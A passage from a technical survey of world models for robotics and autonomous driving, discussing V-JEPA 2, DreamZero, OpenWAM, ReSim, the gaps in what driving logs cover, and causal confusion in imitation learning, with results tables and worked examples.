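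The evidence that the codes help is better. The researchers trained the same model twice on the same mixture of labelled and unlabelled video, once with codes for the unlabelled clips and once with zeros in their place. The codes raised the score on driving video from 13.65 to 16.13 decibels, which is 43% less squared error. On a separate benchmark, they lowered the error in the direction the camera turned by 17%. These gains are much larger than DreamDojo's over action-free pretraining. However, this model trained on labelled and unlabelled video in the same stage, so the zeros may have taught it to ignore the action input, which would make them a weaker baseline.

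Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SCAR*, deal with the reverse case, in which the same movement requires different commands on different robots. Their loss adds a penalty to the usual two terms:

L = rebuilding error + β × information charge + λ × penalty for revealing the robot

While the encoder trains, a second network is trained to predict from the code which robot made the recording. Training rewards the encoder for making this impossible, so the code should keep information about the movement but not about the robot's body. This assumes that the robots choose their movements in the same way. If one robot always pushed left and another always pushed right, the direction of the push would identify the robot, so training would remove the direction from the code.

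The researchers tested the method only in simulation, partly with four types of robot arm doing the same task. Three arms supplied 300 recordings each and the fourth only 10. When the codes came from the real future frames, the model predicted the fourth arm's video better than one trained on raw commands, scoring 18.49 decibels against 16.70. Liu and colleagues treat this as a diagnostic, because a robot that is planning has no future frames to look at. In a more realistic test with 50 recordings from the fourth arm, a network translated raw commands into codes. This scored slightly worse than using the commands directly (17.80 against 17.97), but further fine-tuning raised it to 18.78.

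### One percent of the robot data

*Ropedia W0* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a direct comparison with DreamDojo because its model uses no latent actions. It describes the action in each frame by the camera's position and a drawing of the hand's skeleton as the camera would see it. People and robots share this format, although each drawing keeps the shape of the actual hand or gripper. The model was pretrained on about 10,000 hours of human video, and a further stage mixed in about 3,000 hours of robot video.

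The researchers then post-trained both models on all of DreamDojo's GR-1 data, on a tenth of it and on a hundredth of it. The table gives the scores on the test clips based on NVIDIA's laboratory video. Without human video, Cosmos-Predict2.5 scored 20.58 on the same clips after training on all the robot data.

| Share of robot data | DreamDojo (14 billion parameters) | Ropedia W0 (5 billion) | Ropedia W0 (14 billion active at a time) |
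|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.98 | 20.85 | 23.03 |
| 10% | 19.35 | 21.02 | 23.15 |
| 100% | 21.41 | 21.74 | 23.22 |

DreamDojo with 10% of the robot data did worse than the model trained on all the robot data but no human video. DreamDojo's pretraining improved a model that had plenty of labels, but it did not make up for removing 90% of them. The larger Ropedia W0 with 1% of the robot data beat DreamDojo with all of it. The team behind a rival model ran these tests at 1% and 10%, following DreamDojo's published recipe.

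Some of Ropedia W0's advantage comes from its input, a drawing of where the hand will be in every frame, which already contains part of the picture the model has to predict. On a separate set of robots, removing the drawings lowered the larger model's score by 3.8 decibels. The two projects also started from different video generators. The best evidence for the pretraining is a comparison between two models with the same 5-billion-parameter design, one pretrained and the other starting from an ordinary video generator. The pretrained model did better with 1% of the robot data than the other did with all of it.

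This greatly reduces the robot data needed, but not the labels needed overall. Every pretraining clip needed a camera path and a skeleton. Software estimated most of these labels, and people marked and corrected points on many of the robots' hands. Compared with latent actions, the method moves labelling to an earlier stage.

### How many true labels remain

| Method | Where it uses labels | True labels used |
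|---|---|---|
| Nikulin and colleagues | While learning the codes | At most 128 of 5,000 recordings |
| DreamDojo | Post-training | A set of recordings for each robot |
| Garrido and colleagues | Controller that turns actions into codes | Recordings with the actions to be converted |
| *OneLA* | Training the dynamics model | About 12,900 of 96,000 sampled clips (13%) |
| OnlyAct | Fine-tuning | 300 clips for each game or indoor setting, 100 for driving |
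| *SCAR* | Turning commands into codes | 50 recordings of the new robot arm |
| *Ropedia W0* | All stages | Camera and hand positions for 13,000 hours, plus as little as 1% of the GR-1 data |

The smallest amounts of labelled data are for the simplest controls. OnlyAct's 300 clips cover three commands, such as "turn left" and "move forward", and its 100 driving clips cover movement forwards and sideways. SCAR's 50 recordings teach one simulated arm one task. OneLA's 13% excludes an earlier step, in which its translating networks trained on labelled recordings from the same four sources. Its researchers have not yet tested whether the method adapts efficiently to environments and bodies outside its training data.

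## A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data: V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learns from video without trying to work out the missing actions. Its first stage learned to represent scenes from more than a million hours of action-free video. A second model then learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of DROID robot recordings. Meta's *Introducing V-JEPA 2* presents this as a way to plan robot movements without many expert demonstrations. It is strong evidence that a model trained on enough video needs few action labels.

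### Predicting what a mask hides

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the first stage. Suppose a clip shows a hand pushing a cup. The training program cuts the clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some parts of the picture for the whole clip. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, known as features. A smaller network, the predictor, then estimates the features of the hidden blocks. Training minimises the average difference between the estimate and a target:

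L = | P(E(visible blocks)) − Ē(whole clip) |, averaged over the hidden blocks

E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is a copy of the encoder whose parameters follow E's slowly. Ē supplies the targets, and training does not adjust it directly. This prevents the encoder from giving every clip the same features, which would be perfectly predictable but useless.

Unlike pixels, features can leave out unpredictable details and keep predictable ones, such as the path of a moving object. The largest encoder has a billion parameters and learned from 22 million samples, mostly YouTube videos.

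After this stage, the model is good at observational prediction. In one test, a small classifier used V-JEPA 2's features to predict what a cook would do one second later. The right answer was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. These are forecasts of what cooks usually do, and Assran and colleagues point out that the model's predictions at this stage don't account for the effects of actions an agent might choose.

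### What "unlabeled" means

For the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on DROID's recordings of teleoperated arms. Every recording included the gripper's position, rotation and opening at each moment. The researchers call this data "unlabeled", meaning that they used no rewards, task descriptions or records of whether the attempt succeeded. Later papers repeat the word, which could suggest that the model learned to control a robot without action data. For example, *World Models*, a survey from June 2026, refers to "fewer than 62 hours of unlabeled robot video", though it is otherwise accurate about the method.

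They computed each action as the change in those seven numbers from one frame to the next, at four frames a second. The labels therefore record how the arm moved, not the commands it received or how hard it pushed.

The predictor is a dynamics model with 300 million parameters. It takes the features of the frames so far, the gripper's positions and the actions, and predicts the features of the next frame instead of the image itself. In part of the training, the model predicts a second step from its own first prediction, which reduces the build-up of errors.

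The robot training set contained about 23,000 recordings, including failed attempts. The encoder was trained on about 16,000 hours of video for each labelled hour, compared with 36 in OpenAI's Minecraft project, where the labelled hours served a different purpose.

### Choosing a movement by comparing predictions

V-JEPA 2-AC is not a policy, so the robot needs a planner to choose its actions. The person setting the task supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the planner then works as follows:

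1. The encoder converts the goal photograph and the current camera image into features.
2. A program draws 800 candidate movements at random.
3. The dynamics model predicts the features that would follow each one.
4. The program keeps the ten candidates whose predicted features are closest to those of the goal, and draws 800 new candidates from the range they cover. It does this ten times.
5. The robot makes the resulting movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

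In symbols, the planner looks for the action â that minimises:

distance(â) = | P(â; s, z) − z_goal |

Here s is the gripper's current position, z represents the features of the current image and z_goal represents those of the photograph. The method can compare sequences of several movements, but the researchers found that one movement at a time was enough for their tasks. Choosing each movement takes about 8,000 predictions, or 16 seconds on one graphics card.

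### Results in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, using one ordinary camera and no further training. They compared it with Octo, a policy that had far more labelled training data, having been pretrained on more than a million Open X-Embodiment trajectories and then trained on all of DROID. Each figure combines ten attempts in each laboratory.

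| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so its standard error is up to 11 points, and the lead on most cup tasks is too large to be chance. The box results are harder to interpret because picking up a box includes grasping it, yet the longer task succeeded more than twice as often as the grasp alone. The grasp must have been set up or judged differently in the two tests.

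Most failures came from small inaccuracies. The robot lifted the cup by putting one finger inside it and gripping the rim, which it sometimes missed. The box left more room for error in position, but the robot had to open its fingers wide enough to grasp it.

The longer tasks also needed help from a person. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The planner switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. Without these stages, it would have to plan many steps ahead, and both the prediction errors and the number of possible action sequences grow with every step. At 16 seconds a movement, the 18 steps took nearly five minutes of computing.

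In the second laboratory, the researchers also tested Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, after training it on DROID with actions. Cosmos had already been trained on 20 million hours of video, about 20 times as much as V-JEPA 2. It took four minutes to choose a movement, even though it considered a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2. Despite the additional video, it never completed a pick-and-place task, though it reached the target position in 80% of attempts.

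### What the 62 hours supplied

The first-stage videos showed many cups moving, but nothing in that stage linked "10 cm to the left" in the robot's own coordinates to a particular change in the picture. The 62 hours of robot data supplied that link, and the model's worst weakness shows how much depends on it.

The robot's base is often outside the picture, so the image may not show which way "left" is. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand and kept one that worked. To measure the problem, they then moved the camera around the table and had the arm make 200 random movements at each position. The model inferred each action from the images before and after it. The inferred directions were off by an angle that grew almost in proportion to the camera's angle. The average error was 1.6 cm on movements of about 5 cm.

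Because the error was almost entirely a rotation, one fixed correction per camera position would remove most of it. A robot could work out this correction from a short series of random movements in known directions. Assran and colleagues did not apply it in their tests, but it illustrates how useful a few labels can be when the model has only one thing left to learn.

The model also learned something about contact from the 62 hours of robot data. The researchers gave it the same arm movement twice, once with the gripper closed around a cup and once with it open. It predicted that the cup would move with the gripper when closed and stay in place when open. This tests a counterfactual action, but it is a single example.

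These experiments don't show how much the million hours contributed, since Octo and Cosmos differ from V-JEPA 2-AC in much more than the video they were trained on. The best test would be to train the same predictor on top of an encoder trained on little video. The approach may still work with a frozen encoder, because V-JEPA 2 keeps about 360,000 numbers for each frame, far more than the compact codes in the theorem by Misra's group.

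### Balls that change speed

The planner never considered movements longer than about 13 cm, because they are rare in DROID and the model's predictions for them would be less reliable. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in a much simpler setting. They trained video generators on simulated balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. The first three frames determine everything that follows and nobody intervenes, so the video, unlike the television footage, contains all the information needed to learn the physical laws.

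The models did very well on speeds and sizes within the range they had trained on. With 3 million videos of a rolling ball, the average error in the ball's speed was 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method produces. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. Using a hundred times as much data or a model 14 times larger did not consistently reduce this error.

The project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, shows that models trained only on videos of fast balls made a slow ball speed up when given three frames of it. When the training videos also included mirror images, so that balls moved both ways, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. The models seemed to continue the most similar training video instead of applying a rule. Colour influenced them more than shape, so a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square.

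The results were better when the test cases fell between training examples or combined familiar parts. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, and set aside ten combinations for testing. People judged 67% of the generated videos physically implausible when the model had trained on six combinations, 18% with 30 and 10% with 60. The researchers conclude that developers should add more combinations rather than just more video.

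The study concludes that video generation models fail to learn physical laws, but this is weaker evidence against V-JEPA 2 than it sounds. The study's models had at most 456 million parameters, were trained from scratch on coloured shapes, and predicted pictures, whereas V-JEPA 2 predicts features. A model trained on a million hours of varied video will also meet fewer situations unlike those in its training data. Still, the study shows that the lack of action labels is not the only obstacle, since a model can fail to learn a law that its data fully determine.

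Later work has not settled the question. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) cites a clip generated by Google's Veo 3 of a basketball bouncing down stairs, in which the ball's motion is consistent with gravity and conservation of momentum. But bouncing balls are common in web video, so the clip doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar case. *WorldModelBench* (2025) scores generated videos on five rules, including that solid objects don't pass through each other. These scores detect violations but not their cause. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall only because the written prompt described it falling.

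### Successors to V-JEPA 2

*RoboJEPA* (October 2026) keeps the V-JEPA encoder frozen and studies how to scale up the predictor that learns from actions. The paper calls its recipe the first systematic one for doing this with large-scale data. If performance keeps rising as the predictor grows, 62 hours of robot data was enough to get started but well short of what a robot can use.

Other groups' models, including *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) and *JEPA-WAM* (2026), use the same kind of features but output actions directly, which avoids the slow search. Both belong to a fast-growing family called world-action models, which predict future observations and the robot's actions together.

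### DreamZero: the video first, then the movement

The best-known example is NVIDIA's DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. It receives recent images, the position of the robot's joints and a written instruction, and generates the next 1.6 seconds of video together with the matching movements. The researchers describe this as two steps in one model:

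p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

The first factor is ordinary video prediction, which the generator had already learned from the web. The second is inverse dynamics, as in the Minecraft model, which is easier to learn than a policy. After each stretch of movement, the system replaces the generated frames with real camera images, so errors in the video don't accumulate.

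DreamZero learned from about 500 hours of teleoperated recordings of an AgiBot robot, eight times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC used. Tests took place in new surroundings with new objects. On familiar tasks, it completed 62.2% of the steps on average, compared with 27.4% for the best rival policy, which had also trained on thousands of hours from other robots. On ten tasks that were not in the robot data, such as untying shoelaces, the scores were 39.5% and 16.3%.

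Here too, a version trained on 500 hours of varied recordings scored higher on simple tasks (50%) than one trained on 500 hours of repeated demonstrations (33%). Ye and colleagues suggest that the model has already learned most of what it needs about video, so it mainly has to learn from the robot data which movements produce which changes.

They also tested whether video without actions could teach new tasks. When they added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks, the average score rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. With 20 minutes of video from another robot, it rose to 55.4%. Each score has a standard error of 8 to 10 points, so there is a real possibility that either gain was luck, though their similar size is encouraging.

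DreamZero needs no search, and after heavy optimisation it chooses movements about seven times a second. The drawback is that it doesn't compare alternatives. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the results of thousands of possible arm movements, while DreamZero generates a video of the task going well and a movement to match. Ye and colleagues report that most failures began with a mistake in the video, which the robot then carried out.

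### OpenWAM and the jump from 68.4% to 97.8%

Such systems are hard to compare because they differ in their video generators, data and training. In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) from Stanford University built a system in which they could change one part at a time. A different project called *OpenWAM* (2026) appeared a month earlier and also compares designs.

The Stanford group started from a video generator with 5 billion parameters and trained it further on 14,640 hours of video, about half of it simulated. Most of the video came with action labels, but the researchers didn't use the labels at this stage. They then added a network for actions and trained the whole system on labelled demonstrations.

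On LIBERO-Long, a simulated set of longer manipulation tasks, the version that began with the original video generator succeeded 68.4% of the time, while the version with extra training on unlabelled video reached 97.8%. The researchers also altered the second version so that each stretch of video depends only on what came before it, and they say the comparison can't separate the effect of this change from that of the extra training. Both versions learned the tasks from the same labelled demonstrations, so the result shows that video makes labels more useful, not that it replaces them.

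The order in which the system generated video and actions mattered less. Across four LIBERO sets, generating the video first gave 98.6%, generating the actions first gave 96.8%, and the other two designs fell in between.

A second experiment tested cause and effect more directly. For each of 160 starting states, Yu and colleagues returned the simulator to that state 16 times and ran a different sequence of actions each time. A dynamics model then had to predict the result of each sequence. A prediction counted as correct if it looked more like the actual result of its sequence than like any of the other 15 results. Guessing would score 6%.

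| Training data | Correct among 2 outcomes | Correct among 16 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations | 68.3% | 21.1% |
| Alternative actions | 93.6% | 71.3% |
| Both | 91.8% | 67.7% |

The model trained on demonstrations did poorly because demonstrators rarely take different actions in the same situation. Data on alternative actions also helped an inverse dynamics model that the researchers trained once and reused on four new tasks. Its average success rate rose from 21.5% with demonstrations alone to 84.0% with both kinds of data, although the researchers adapted the video model to each task.

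### Does the movement cause what the model predicted?

The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports on a survey of about a hundred papers by researchers at Fudan University and other institutions. Their main objection is that no measure, including scores for picture quality, tests whether a model's predicted future and the movement it executes agree causally. On a benchmark called "Wow, Where, Val!", which checks whether a generated video yields a movement a robot can carry out, many convincing videos had success rates near zero.

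DreamZero's movements closely match those in its generated videos, but this doesn't show that objects will behave as they do in the videos. If a video shows the hand closing loosely around a cup and the cup rising anyway, the robot can copy the hand perfectly and still leave the cup on the table. Success rates reveal such errors only when they make the robot fail the task.

The Stanford test with 16 outcomes is a partial answer because it holds the starting point fixed and changes only the action. But the arm ends up in a different place after most of the 16 sequences, so a model could often identify the right outcome by predicting the arm's position correctly, even if it got the object wrong. A stricter score would measure only whether the model got the objects right. The test also examines a separate dynamics model rather than the videos that the robot's own policy generates.

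Other researchers are working on related checks. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) proposes a diagnostic for models in the V-JEPA family, and *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) compares action sequences from V-JEPA 2-AC with a physics simulation. On a real robot, a test like Stanford's would need 16 resets and 16 labelled movements for each starting point.

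## Driving logs: many action labels, few unusual actions

Action labels are scarce for robots but plentiful for cars. A modern car already handles steering, throttle and braking as electronic signals, so it can easily log them alongside its camera footage. Huawei trained the driving system described in *World Engine* (2026) on more than 80,000 hours of logs from over 100 cities, over 200 times the length of DROID. But such logs contain little information about actions that drivers avoid, such as steering into a wall. The shortage in driving data is therefore almost entirely one of unusual actions rather than labels.

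### The empty cells

Researchers use the word coverage for the range of actions that a dataset contains in each kind of situation. Suppose someone sorts a year of driving by what the camera showed and what the driver did. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| What the camera shows | Driver keeps going straight | Driver brakes | Driver steers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road with an exit on the right | 900,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
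| Stopped van ahead, free lane on the right | 0 | 30,000 | 8,000 |
| Wall along the right-hand side | 400,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The expected count in each cell is:

N × p(o) × π(a | o)

N is the number of recorded moments, p(o) is how often the situation occurs, and π(a | o) is how often drivers respond to it with action a. Recording ten times as much driving would multiply every other cell by ten, but the two zeros would stay zero because π is zero there. The effect of steering into the wall is not identifiable from these logs, because a model could predict anything for that cell without contradicting a recording. Better labels wouldn't help, since every label in the table is correct.

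*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the few risky encounters in driving logs almost always end safely, because the driver usually resolves them in time. A model trained on these logs therefore learns what follows danger almost entirely from cases that ended well.

### How a model can ignore a dangerous command

Suppose a driving dynamics model receives an image of a stopped van and a command to hold its speed. In its training recordings, drivers who came this close to a van always braked or went round it. Two rules fit those recordings equally well. The first is that the car moves as commanded and hits whatever is in its path. The second is that cars near a van always avoid it, whatever the command. Training cannot favour the first rule, because no recorded driver kept going towards a van at this distance.

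A model that has learned the second rule may show the car stopping despite the command, or show it following the commanded path while the van vanishes. Either video can look convincing.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* reports a test of this on two existing models, Vista and GEM. The researchers selected 100 accidents from dashcam video and started the predictions 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received one image and the path the car actually took, but the models often generated a future without a collision. Some of these misses are understandable because one image doesn't show how fast another car is moving, but less so half a second before impact.

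Such errors are especially harmful to a planner, which picks the action with the best predicted result and therefore tends to choose cells where the model is wrongly optimistic. *SAFER* (2026) explains that searching beyond the model's coverage can find better manoeuvres than those in the data, but the experience needed to correct the model there consists of failures.

### ReSim: unsafe driving from a simulator

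Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *ReSim*, filled some of the empty cells with driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained a video generator on three sources:

| Source | Clips | Action labels | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDV, web video | 4 million | Rough commands such as "turning left", estimated from the video | Ordinary |
| NAVSIM, logs from real cars | 85,000 | The car's path | Ordinary |
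| CARLA, simulation | 88,000 | The car's path | About half ordinary, half hazardous |

In the hazardous clips, a competent automatic driver controls the car for one second and a simple rule takes over for the next four. The rule may turn the wheel, force a lane change, or disable the brakes and apply full throttle behind another vehicle. The choice is random, so the scene no longer determines the command. These clips make up only about 1% of the total.

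During training, Yang and colleagues hide the car's path for half of the NAVSIM clips so that the model also learns to predict without it. They always provide the path for the CARLA clips, because sudden swerves cannot be predicted from the preceding images, and the researchers feared that unexplained swerves would interfere with what the model learns about normal driving.

The ReSim paper measures how well a model follows commands by using an inverse dynamics model to estimate the car's path from each generated video. The score, called Trajectory Difference, is the distance between this path and the true one, so lower is better. The test used 540 clips from Waymo's public dataset, which ReSim was not trained on.

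| Video | Score when the model receives the path | Score when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Real footage | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Vista | 1.89 | 5.68 |
| ReSim without simulated clips | 1.18 | 1.47 |
| ReSim | 0.86 | 1.13 |

The score for real footage shows the error of the measurement itself. Adding the simulated clips cut the difference by 27%, from 1.18 to 0.86. But the commands in this test were paths that human drivers had taken, so the table shows only that unsafe examples improved the response to ordinary commands.

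There was no real footage to compare with for unsafe commands. NVIDIA could test DreamDojo on unusual actions by having a robot perform them, but deliberately crashing cars is much less practical. Yang and colleagues asked 15 people to make 40 comparisons each between videos from the three models. ReSim received the most votes for realism and for following the path. These votes can show whether the car left the road as commanded, but they are much weaker evidence that a real crash would unfold that way.

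The ReSim paper also tested whether the model's predictions help a car choose between plans, using 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two policies fails and the other succeeds. ReSim generated a video of each policy's plan, and another model, trained on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other faults, scored the videos. On NAVSIM's driving measure, the policies alone scored 47.7 and 47.2, and averaging their plans scored 66.8. Choosing by ReSim's predictions scored 74.1, compared with 69.7 when ReSim was trained without the simulated clips and 94.2 for a perfect choice. The unsafe clips therefore improved decisions, though most of the gap to a perfect choice remained. ReSim needed two minutes to generate four seconds of video, and it sometimes showed a car passing through a parapet.

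### Real crashes without steering logs

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* used real crashes instead of simulated ones. Its model trained on 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,939 clips from a collection of accident videos, 6,194 of which show a crash. Training gave extra weight to the parts of the image showing other road users, since a crash may begin in a small area.

The accident videos fill gaps in the driving logs, but they came without the car's path, which serves as the action label, so software had to estimate it from the pictures. The model predicted imminent collisions more faithfully than existing models did and kept a fairly low rate of false alarms. The false-alarm test included 50 accident-free clips from the same collection, so a model that had simply learned to associate dashcam footage with crashes would have failed it.

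### "What if" questions at Waymo and Wayve

Waymo (2026) also generates rare events. It built the Waymo World Model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, because Genie 3 learned from a much wider range of video than Waymo's own cars have recorded. The Waymo model has simulated a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. It also accepts driving commands, and Waymo says it can replay a past drive along a different route to test, for example, whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Waymo's announcement includes video examples but no figures on how accurately the model responds to unusual commands.

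According to Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025), users can set the car's speed and the curvature of its path. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the next version, GAIA-3, cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests to a fifth, and that early studies found its simulated tests closely matched real driving. These results don't separate unusual actions from ordinary ones.

A "what if" question about a particular drive is also harder than predicting the result of an action in general. In an example from Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, a car approaches an intersection and a red car then comes out of a side street. What would the camera have recorded if the first car had accelerated? The red car would still have come out, but a model that receives only the earlier images and the new command has no way of knowing about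 it. The two predictions are:

p(video | earlier images, new action) and p(video under the new action | earlier images, what really happened next)

Real logs never show what would have happened if the driver had acted differently, because each episode happens only once, with one action. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the CARLA simulator to run the same scene again with a different action. Two models of different types failed to match the true result. Performance improved substantially when they took objects from the recorded continuation, redrew them from the new camera position and let the unchanged model fill in the rest. Their test covers only about a second after the action changes, before other drivers have time to react.

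### When a policy mistakes an effect for a cause

Missing combinations in the data also mislead policies. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that a policy can do worse when it receives more information. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees both the road and the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. The same design, trained with the dashboard covered, learns to brake for pedestrians.

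An invented example shows why training doesn't reveal the mistake. Suppose the policy makes ten decisions a second, the light shows whether the previous decision was to brake, and the driver brakes for three seconds in every minute. A policy that copies the light is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which is 2 decisions in 600, so it is 99.7% accurate. When the policy drives the car, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes and the light never comes on.

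De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by another group in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which one policy also received the car's recent path:

| Measure | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on the expert's recorded actions (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the expert better but drove worse. The collision counts varied widely, and covariate shift, in which a policy's own actions lead it into situations unlike those in its training data, is another possible explanation. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some researchers blame this shift.

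*PlanT 2.0* (2025) gives a clearer example of causal confusion, in a driving policy trained on the decisions of an automatic expert. In simulated scenes with an obstacle ahead and oncoming traffic, the researchers rotated the car by hand. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the policy's target speed jumped as if the road were clear. The expert starts to turn only when the road is clear, so the policy had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that it could go.

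The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. A network splits each observation into separate factors, such as the pedestrian and the light.
2. A single policy trains with random subsets of the factors hidden, so that it can act on any subset. Thirty factors give 2³⁰ subsets, or about a billion.
3. The learner finds the right subset by intervention. It either asks an expert what to do where the subsets disagree most, or lets the policy act on different subsets and compares the total rewards. Giving each factor its own weight reduces the search to 30 numbers.

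They tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games, adding a record of the previous action to each. On the control tasks, after tens of practice runs, the policy performed nearly as well as one that had never seen the misleading record. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games. The method would be hard to apply on a road, because some of the candidate policies would fail to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that needs only recordings, but its designers must know in advance that the misleading factor is the previous action.

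### CausalWAM

In *CausalWAM*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to learn what drives an action from recordings alone. They study world-action models such as DreamZero, which predict images and actions from one internal description of the scene. The model must keep track of the tablecloth to predict the next image of a robot stacking blocks, but it needs only the blocks and the gripper to choose the movement.

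Cheng and colleagues prove that a model that fits the demonstrations perfectly uses at least as many factors to choose each part of the action as the demonstrator did, and may use more. If training also limits the model to at most the true number of factors, it must use exactly the right ones, though it may label them differently. Schur's rule for the televisions is similar because it gives actions only as much influence as the footage requires.

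The proof allows the tablecloth to be correlated with the blocks, but it assumes that every combination of factor values is possible, so it does not cover a factor that always accompanies a true cause. There is also a practical risk. In the example above, the brake light alone predicts 99.7% of the driver's decisions, so a penalty on using many factors could favour the light over the pedestrian, the distance and the speed.

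In a synthetic test with 20 factors, four of which drove the action, the method recovered the information in those four almost completely. For robots, the researchers gave NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 model an additional path that concentrates on a few parts of the image. This nearly doubled the average success rate across 17 simulated kitchen tasks. On the four tasks where it did best, the full model succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% when it used only the selected image parts and 24.5% when it used the same number of random parts.

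This is good evidence that the selection finds what matters for those tasks. It doesn't show that the theorem explains the gain, because the model can still use the whole image through its original path. Cheng and colleagues tested robot arms, not cars, and their method identifies the causes of an action rather than its effects. For driving, *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes how to repair a trained planner without retraining it. The method uses physics to judge what can be a cause, and this test doesn't depend on which combinations the logs contain.

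### Would a larger fleet record everything?

Enough cars would eventually record some rare events, though not all. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a crash occurs in the United States about once every 535,000 miles and that 0.064% of crashes involve a tree, or one tree crash every 836 million miles. At those rates, Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles would include about 370 crashes and most likely none with a tree. A million cars each driving 10,000 miles a year would record about 19,000 crashes a year, 12 of them with a tree. Huawei's system already runs on more than a million vehicles.

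Drivers rarely hit trees on purpose. Many have skidded, fallen asleep or swerved to avoid something else, so recordings of these crashes mix the effect of steering with the effect of a hidden influence, such as ice or a late reaction. Because of this confounding, a dozen such recordings would be a poor guide to what a deliberate swerve on a dry road would do. Some shortcuts also remain however much data is added. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a case in which copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem.

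*World Engine* reports that as the logged training data grew from 12,000 to 103,000 scenes, a driving policy kept improving in common situations but levelled off in rare ones. The researchers then took a policy trained on about 50,000 scenes and rebuilt the situations in which it tended to fail as simulations with altered traffic. After training in these simulations, the policy succeeded in 88.9% of 288 rare test scenes, up from 73.7%. The researchers estimate that matching this gain with ordinary logs would take roughly ten times as much data, but this extrapolates well beyond the range they tested.

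Further training on recordings of the rare situations was not enough by itself. It left the success rate at 73.4%, probably because each recording shows only one way of responding. Simulated practice also helped the system that Huawei had trained on 80,000 hours. In simulated tests, the system then had 45.5% fewer collisions with vehicles that cut in. It needed no safety interventions in a 200-kilometre road test, while the original system needed one, but a difference of one could easily be chance. The method takes its starting points from the logs, so it cannot recreate a kind of event that no car has recorded.

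## Simulators and robots' own trials

Driving logs lack dangerous actions and robot demonstrations lack clumsy ones because drivers and operators avoid them. The people in both kinds of recording chose their actions for their own reasons. Researchers can instead choose the actions themselves in a physics simulator or when a robot practises on its own.

### Why a random choice removes confounding

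Suppose a person pushes 200 cups with lids towards a line on a table. Half of the cups are full, and the person knows which ones, but the camera cannot see this. An empty cup reaches the line 60% of the time after a gentle push and 90% after a hard one. A full cup reaches it 10% of the time after a gentle push and 40% after a hard one. A hard push therefore raises a cup's chance of reaching the line by 30 percentage points, whether it is full or empty.

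The person knows that full cups need more force, and pushes 80 of the 100 full cups hard but only 20 of the 100 empty ones. The table compares the expected results with those when a coin toss decides each push.

| Who chooses | Push | Full cups | Empty cups | Cups that reach the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Hard | 80 | 20 | 32 + 18 = 50 of 100 |
| Person | Gentle | 20 | 80 | 2 + 48 = 50 of 100 |
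| Coin | Hard | 50 | 50 | 20 + 45 = 65 of 100 |
| Coin | Gentle | 50 | 50 | 5 + 30 = 35 of 100 |

In the person's recordings, the force of the push seems to make no difference, although every action label is correct. The coin toss reveals the full 30 points. If w stands for the hidden weight, a model trained on the recordings learns:

p(o′ | o, a) = Σ_w p(o′ | o, a, w) × p(w | o, a)

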